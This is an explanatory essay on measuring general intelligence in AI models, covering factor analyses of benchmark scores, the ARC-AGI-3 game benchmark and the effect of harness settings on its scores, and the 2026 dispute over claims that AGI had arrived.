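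The floor also depends on which tasks are in the set. Adding a task can lower the floor or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A model can therefore seem to get further from general intelligence just because researchers have looked harder for its weak spots.

The same would happen to a person. On 100 unrelated tests, an ordinary person's worst result would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below average. Real abilities are correlated, so the worst result would be less extreme, but hardly anyone is average or better at everything. A floor at the level of the average person is therefore a standard most people could not meet. Whether to compare a model with one person or with all experts became a separate dispute in 2026.

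How much a low floor matters in practice depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, a single number, *p*, controls this. For abilities θ with weights *w* that add up to 1, the combined score is

$$S = \left(\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose that a job needs three abilities equally and a system's levels are 9, 9 and 1.

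| Value of *p* | Meaning | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average, so strengths fully make up for weaknesses | 6.3 |
| Close to 0 | Strengths partly make up for weaknesses | 4.3 |
| −1 | Strengths make up for little | 2.5 |
| Very large and negative | Only the weakest ability counts | 1.0 |

The right value differs from job to job. A good calendar easily makes up for a poor memory for future tasks, but a good sense of space can't make up for never having learned the movements of driving. Measuring a system's distance from AGI by its weakest ability assumes that strengths elsewhere can never make up for a weakness, whereas adding up ten abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, assumes that they always can.

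### One factor behind most scores

Researchers have also studied the profile by comparing many models. They treated each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, and looked for a counterpart to Spearman's general factor in people.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models ranking high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

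The next step is usually factor analysis or a closely related method, principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, and calculates what share of the variation that is. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component accounted for about half of the variation, and that every benchmark contributed positively to it.

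Other studies found larger shares. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though as many as three factors were larger than chance would produce. The table includes three more studies from 2026: Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and *AGC-Bench*, which measures creativity.

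| Study | Models | Tests | Share captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

In people, the first factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%, so language models appear to have a stronger general factor than we do. But the shares are not directly comparable, because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component captures

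$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and 51% for fifty. Even five completely unrelated tests would give 20%.

Not every study found a single factor. A 2023 analysis of 29 models found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a method for rating what each test question demands, treats this conflict as a sign that the tests cover too narrow a range of abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different range, just as children and adults take different tests. Hendrycks and colleagues' list may also be too narrow, because a set of human abilities can miss weaknesses that people do not have.

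Release dates inflate the correlations too. Almost any model from 2025 beats almost any model from 2020 at everything, so including both makes all the tests look related. Krakauer corrected for this by estimating each benchmark's trend in scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%, so release date explains some but not most of the common factor.

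Krakauer also suggests that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

The next part of the argument is weaker still. After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign of hidden specialisation. But all five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

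### Why a common factor does not show a general ability

Suppose three companies each split their spending equally between training on mathematics and training on pictures, and training on one has no effect on the other.

| Company | Spending on each skill | Mathematics score | Picture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 80 | 20 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor, the size of the budget, captures 100% of the variation. This happens even though no model in the example has a general ability that serves both tasks.

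The table also shows how a strong common factor is compatible with a very jagged profile. If people average 95 on the pictures, all three models do very badly on them. Factor analysis doesn't detect this because it first subtracts each test's average across the models, which removes any weakness they share equally and leaves only the differences between them.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. These worlds roughly match the two readings of unevenness, and the scattered-gaps reading requires something like the deep world.

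Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model programs by itself, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the labs' spending on specialised practice, discussed above, is probably better evidence.

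Krakauer raises the related difficulty that one would expect a common factor in language models' scores even if the models had no general ability. Companies build each model to beat the last, using overlapping training data and often training with the benchmarks in mind, whereas nobody designed the people psychologists study to do well on the tests.

### Six systems with the same shape

*Using profiles of cognitive capability* (August 2026) studied the shape of the ability profile, which factor analysis discards. It had two language models rate almost 20,000 questions from 22 benchmarks on how much each demanded of various abilities, using a scale from 0 to 5. It then estimated a system's level on each of eight abilities from the questions the system got right and wrong. This is like measuring the height a high-jumper can clear, which predicts the next jump better than knowing that 85% of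 past attempts succeeded.

The researchers tested three Google models and three from OpenAI, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that their ability profiles had much the same shape. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the average level across models ranged from 5.59 for general knowledge to 0.29 for object permanence, while the models' overall levels differed by only about one unit. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, well ahead of the next best model at 2.37, so the shape can change, but its strong and weak areas were still much the same as the other models'.

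The similarity suggests that the unevenness comes mainly from what the two companies share, such as huge amounts of text and similar training methods, and less from either company's priorities. This is consistent with both readings, because similar training could leave both companies' models with the same gaps in a general ability or give them the same kind of narrow competence.

It is less certain how weak the systems' weakest abilities are. Each ability has its own rating scale, so a 4 for memory may not be as demanding as a 4 for planning, and some of the five-unit spread may come from differences between the scales. The estimates are also least reliable for the weakest abilities. The questions are mostly text, none of the six systems is a late-2026 frontier model, and no people took the test. The result shows that the systems resemble one another, but it does not show how far they are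 from human ability.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with people on three tests that psychologists use with patients. The tests involve completing a grid of patterns, sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, and searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. The ten models' average scores on these tests closely followed their general benchmark scores (correlation 0.86), but their scores on the picture version of the grid puzzles were almost unrelated to general ability (correlation 0.09).

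The researchers also checked whether each model found the same parts of the tests hard as people did. The correlation between two people was typically about 0.79. For eight of the ten models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative. A negative correlation means that a model tended to do relatively well where people struggled. Models of this kind produced the 75% common factor, so a strong common factor can occur even when the models' pattern of mistakes is unlike that of people.

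People and models make different mistakes in the box search. People mostly forget which boxes they have opened, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models had the full record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's average rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with a text description that added no new information.

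The two exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose correlations of 0.72 and 0.79 were about as high as those between two people. They were also among the strongest models tested, as we would expect under the scattered-gaps reading if better models become more like us. This is at most an early sign, because it rests on two models and a comparison with only about ten people.

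## March to December 2026: the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles go from almost unsolved to solved

A high score on most of the tests described so far could mean that a model is capable, or only that its training covered similar questions. These two explanations predict the most different results on tasks that training did not cover, and the ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to build such tasks. Chollet published the first version in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people with no special knowledge, hard for current machines, and different enough from one another that memorising old ones helps little with a new one.

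### Two generations of grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, every "before" grid contains a red line and some scattered blue squares, and in every "after" grid the blue squares have slid until they touch the line. The line is horizontal in the examples and vertical in the new grid. Most adults would see what to do within a minute, without using anything they learned at school.

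Language models were very bad at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while a program that tried huge numbers of possible rules could reach 50%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet wrote that adapting to something new requires knowing many operations and being able to combine them into a new procedure for the task. He thought language models knew more than enough operations but could not combine them.

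In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote in an announcement that Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but had harder puzzles, and o3 scored under 3%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this "clear evidence" that the best models had far less than human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not have been evidence of the opposite. At the end of 2025, the best entry in ARC Prize's public competition scored 24%. A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden part of the test, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI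 System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

Some of this progress came from practice on the format. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, without being told which colour each digit stands for. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models nevertheless used the correct colours in their reasoning, which they could hardly have done without seeing ARC puzzles in training. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that the models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered a task, and that this had led to new forms of contamination. A model can get better at a kind of puzzle by training on similar examples, without seeing the hidden questions.

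### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games in March 2026. It has 135 handmade games, 25 of which anyone can play. At each step the player gets a screen of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The actions have names like ACTION3, so the only way to learn what one does is to try it.

One game, cd82, has a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner of the screen. ACTION3 rotates the container and ACTION5 dips it in the paint or pours. The player has to discover what both actions do, guess that the pattern is a target, and work out that turning the container the right way before dipping it reproduces the pattern.

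Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and received $115, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each one without special training. Many players did not finish. ARC Prize reports that five of the 14 people who tried a game called wa30 completed all nine levels, and that six of the ten who tried vc33 completed all seven, while one completed none.

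A model's score on each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number of actions, squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the sixth level has six times the weight of the first. The table applies this scoring to an invented game in which the human baseline is 20 actions at every level.

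| What the model does | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Completes all six levels in 20 actions each | 100% |
| Completes all six levels in 40 actions each | 25% |
| Completes only the first three levels, in 20 actions each | 29% |
| Completes only the first level, in 20 actions | 5% |
| Completes only the first level, in 100 actions | 0.2% |

A score of 100% is therefore well above a typical person's. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

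### Near zero in the spring

At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.51%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that ARC Prize saw the low scores as a sign that AI systems were still far from human-like adaptability. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models' games for the causes of failure. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but never used that to form a theory of the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that ACTION3 rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen ACTION5 affect the paint, but it never connected the two.

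The models also mistook the games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. Other mistaken guesses included Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Completing a level could reinforce a model's mistake about the rules. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The mistake did not matter there, but the second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

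These recordings looked like very good evidence that the models were not generally intelligent. The models were applying patterns from their training data where they did not fit, and solving one level helped them little with the next.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* attributed the contrast to AI's struggle with the "fluid, not crystallized" intelligence that the test demands. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about something new, and crystallized intelligence is the use of stored knowledge.

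### What the standard harness discards

OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness, the software around the model in a test, could also explain much of the low score. A harness determines which tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work it can see, and what happens when the record of that work gets too long.

These choices matter a great deal in a long game because the model's parameters are fixed, so everything it has learned about the game has to be in the text it receives at the next step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two things that ARC Prize's standard harness left out of that text.

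Before each move, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning in private. The standard harness deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves and brief notes. The model therefore lost any plan it had not written in its notes and had to work out the game again at every step.

When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, so if each square takes at least one character, the record can hold at most about 42 screens. In a game called ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 that it could move a mirror's axis. At one screen per step, everything before about step 185 would already have been dropped.

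OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. It kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old moves, it used compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had officially got past the first.

Researchers call the difference between a model's score in one setup and its score in a better one an elicitation gap. Here the gap was 25 points, and closing it required no changes to the model or hints about the games. OpenAI stood to benefit from the result, but ARC Prize later found the same effect in its own tests.

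This makes the recordings from May harder to interpret. A player who loses their train of thought after every move would be expected to miss the connection between what ACTION3 does and what ACTION5 does. But lost reasoning does not explain all the errors. A player with a perfect memory could still mistake a key game for Breakout, and Opus's false theory about clicking lasted into the second level of ka59, so it had evidently been kept in the notes.

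ARC Prize uses a minimal setup because companies tune their own harnesses to their own models, and a common harness makes comparisons between companies fairer. It also expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. This is not an absurd demand, since a person who lost their memory every few seconds could keep a diary. But the human testers did not have to rely on notes, so the setup that keeps a model's reasoning gives a fairer comparison with people.

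### Harnesses that supply a method

Other groups went much further than restoring the model's memory. One custom harness reached 36% on the public games the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, according to the forum thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) introduced Schema, a harness that makes a model play roughly like a physicist studying an unknown system.

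1. The model decides what the objects on the screen are and which of their properties matter. In cd82, these would include the container and the direction it faces.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change the screen.
3. It checks the program's predictions against the record of what actually happened, and revises the program where they disagree.
4. It plans a solution inside the program, plays it in the real game, and revises again if something unexpected happens.

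With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had officially scored 13.33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues ran each game once. If the score was below 80, they reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the totals somewhat.

The public games are also "materially easier" than the hidden ones, according to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, and companies can train on them. Rodionov (2026), who studied which parts of a harness coding agents need for these games, also saturated the public set. He warned that the result applied only to that set, because the model was newer than the games and nobody had tested the method on hidden ones.

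ARC Prize's 2026 competition provided evidence from hidden games. The first milestone award, for the round that ended on June 30, went to Tufa Labs for "The Duck", a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the final with 72.56%. The winning systems can run offline, without access to a company's frontier model. By comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fairly recent Chinese model, scored only 5.81% in ARC Prize's *Results*.

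It is unclear how much of the credit for these scores belongs to the models and how much to the engineers who wrote the harnesses. Chollet had warned that engineers can put their own intelligence into a program, and a harness is a program that engineers write. Schema contains a good idea for games of this kind, which is to treat each one as a small program with fixed rules and reconstruct it. That works well because the ARC-AGI-3 games do have fixed rules and no randomness. It would help less with tasks that lack fixed rules, such as dealing with a rude customer or interpreting an ambiguous contract.

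OpenAI's two settings include no strategy for playing, so the improvement from 13% to 38% shows an ability Sol already had. The rest of the improvement, up to 95%, came from Sol and a method that people had designed. To reach such scores without that method, a model would have had to find an equivalent by itself.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model on hidden games in both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps the model's reasoning between steps and uses compaction. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

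| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping the model's reasoning affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. In the standard harness, the score fell steeply as the model reasoned less, except that no reasoning scored almost 18 points higher than low reasoning. A model with no private reasoning may put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps, but ARC Prize does not test this.

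TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. Using the adapter for both models would also be fair. According to intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% that way. Astra's improvement over Sol is very large in both comparisons.

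Astra also learned quickly. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its lead over the typical tester is probably larger, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, since machines might need far more exploration. Programs that search by brute force still need it, but frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

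The efficiency is in moves rather than computing. The best run cost $18,817, which is $171 a game even if it covered all 110 games outside the public set, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses. Chollet's definition is about how much experience a learner needs, so the number of moves is the right measure for it, but cost matters to anyone who wants to use the skill.

The recordings also show that Astra developed a shorthand for its notes in a game with rotating and extending parts. A line like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a sequence of changes to the parts of colours 8 and 10. Astra listed which square on the screen worked which control, and kept track of its position and unfinished plans. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and compact. This note-taking is close to the method that Schema imposes, but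 no harness required Astra to do it.

When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

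By the time the foundation published its 2026 results on December 4, Astra was no longer an exception. The table combines Faisal's account with the foundation's results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

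GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, so which one ranks higher depends on the setup.

### A jump or a steep climb

The scattered-gaps reading fits a weakness that disappears quickly once a general ability is good enough. ARC-AGI-3 scores seem to show this, rising from under 1% to 99.9% in six months, but the rise was sudden partly because the harness changed. In the standard harness, the best score climbed very steeply but in several steps, from 0.51% in March to 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in November. Claude Opus 5 had also scored 30.2% by the time Astra was released.

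The scoring rule makes the rise in scores look even steeper. If a model that finishes every level goes from using five times as many actions as a human to twice as many and then the same number, its score goes from 4% to 25% to 100%. Extra weight on later levels has a similar effect, because a model that always gets stuck halfway scores much less than half. Anyone who looked only at the total scores could mistake ordinary improvement for a new ability.

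Several models below the frontier now do well on the grid puzzles but score close to zero on the games, which is a different problem for the view that models' gaps are scattered.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
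| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, that ability should have helped more with the games. A model could have become good at grids by training on grids, which have been public since 2019. The harness may also hold these models back, and exploring over hundreds of steps is harder than solving a puzzle shown in full. Still, a score of 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 would have looked close to human-level reasoning in 2025, and a model can now reach it while failing almost completely on the next test in the series.

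### Practice on similar games

Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 is unusually well suited to such training because its games restart on demand and score themselves, which meets all of Karpathy's requirements for practice. A company could generate thousands of small games with unexplained rules. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this for Astra.

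If it did, the result is weaker evidence of how general the model is, as in the earlier calculation with neon signs, but it is still evidence. Someone who has practised on a thousand small games still has to work out the rules of the next one. Astra did that in hidden games it had not seen before, in fewer moves than most people who finished them, and many of the human testers had presumably played video games before. After September 2026, it is therefore very hard to maintain the strongest version of the non-general reading, which is that language models can only reuse patterns from training and cannot learn a new set of rules.

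A weaker claim may still hold, that the models learn new rules well in small, fully visible worlds where nothing happens at random and every attempt has a clear outcome, but much less well elsewhere. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded in scope, with fixed mechanics and goals, and says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. On the day of Astra's release, Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model what looked like a real advance and was delighted that it built symbolic models of the games, which he had long argued AI would need. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and similarly expected it to work best where answers are easy to check. Astra's score of 41.4% on the professional tasks of AutomationBench fits that guess, but those tasks differ from the games in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which difference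 matters.

### Chollet's forecast

In the abstract for a late 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the text-prediction stage, "has plateaued on true generalization". In February 2026, shortly before the ARC-AGI-3 launch, he predicted that frontier models would saturate the new test in about a year. He said they did badly with a minimal harness, but that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted the test directly, as they had with ARC-AGI-2.

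Astra took about half that time. In a September post reproduced in the Hacker News discussion of Astra, Chollet wrote that this progress came "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He expected the speed to surprise many people and the new models to challenge views formed from earlier ones.

This is a change of forecast by the person whose tests had supplied much of the evidence for the view that the models are not generally intelligent, though it is a forecast about one benchmark rather than about general intelligence. His original prediction also depended on how hard the labs targeted the test, so the early result could mean that the models improved faster than he expected, that the companies trained for the test more than he expected, or both. The post does not separate these explanations.

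ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". This was consistent with its statement at the launch in March, when every frontier model scored under 1%, that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was an AGI. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test for what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

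## 2026: the argument over whether general intelligence has arrived

ARC Prize would not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, but within three days of the model's release, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said that AGI had arrived. Academics had been arguing about the same claim since February 2026, when the journal *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. The four, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, concluded that the language models of the time were generally intelligent.

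### The argument in Nature

A common informal definition of general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, highlights the four academics' question about this definition, "which human?" If it means the best person at each task, nobody who ever lived would qualify.

1. People have general intelligence, and they are our clearest example of it.
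2. No person can do everything, and everyone makes mistakes. General intelligence therefore cannot require perfection or mastery of every task. It requires breadth, meaning abilities in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines the same way.
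4. Judged that way, current language models have both breadth and depth.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence for the fourth step. The lowest is literacy and adequate conversation. The middle is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad or PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which the four do not require because so few people achieve them. They judged that frontier models had reached the first two tiers. In a direct test of the first tier, another San Diego team found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

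The second step matters most for the question of unevenness because it treats gaps in ability as common to people and models. The four also answer several objections.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Models do not set their own goals | An oracle that only answers questions, but answers them accurately, would still be intelligent |
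| Models make things up | People have false memories and state them confidently |
| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a year |
| Models have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if things were different |

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, several philosophers found these replies too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that the argument defines general intelligence through human tasks, then dismisses those that need a body as a human-centred bias. Will Conner thought that an intelligent being without a body or goals might lack *general* intelligence, which could require forming new goals in new situations and adapting to what happens. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the four move from "general intelligence" to "AGI"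 as if the two terms meant the same thing.

The reply about the chess masters is the weakest of the five because it is right only about who plays better chess today. If both players took up bridge, most people would bet on the one who needed a year to master chess, and Chollet's definition of intelligence measures that difference in learning speed.

### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 3 press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide for themselves.

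Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but this had not happened because people define the term differently.

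Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Huang had said much the same in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman's unusual test was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had been achieved, but added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). In September he did not mention that test or any other.

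Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" in what amounted to "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). An incentive is a reason to give Huang's word little weight, and Brockman's too, but it does not make the claim false. The bigger problem is that nobody can check the claim without a definition. OpenAI has long defined general intelligence in terms of most economically valuable work, and Astra's 41.4% on professional tasks looks well short of that.

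Investors did not react to Astra's release as if everything had changed, either. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that the best place to look for a reaction is the real interest rate, the interest rate after inflation. His rule of thumb is that this rate should rise about one percentage point for each extra point of growth investors expect, but it hardly moved. This is evidence about expected growth, and a system could be generally intelligent without being cheap or reliable enough to cause a boom.

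### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. The table describes some of the tests, and the last column shows roughly who could pass them.

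| Test | What the machine has to do | Which people could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Hold a conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's | Nearly everyone |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | Nearly every adult |
| Robot student test | Enrol at a university and earn a degree | University graduates |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | No single person |
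| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Do at least eight of ten very different tasks | Probably no single person |

The evidence for Astra covers only part of this list. For the imitation game, the society relies on results from earlier GPT models. It reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Other proposed abilities were not tested directly on Astra.

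Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The result comes close to the top tier of evidence in the *Nature* argument. But the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, while Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The combined result should not automatically be credited to either model alone.

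Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose their ten tasks for a bet at the end of 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set the terms. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. For Brundage to break even, the probability *p* of eight successes has to satisfy

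$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p \approx 0.91.$$

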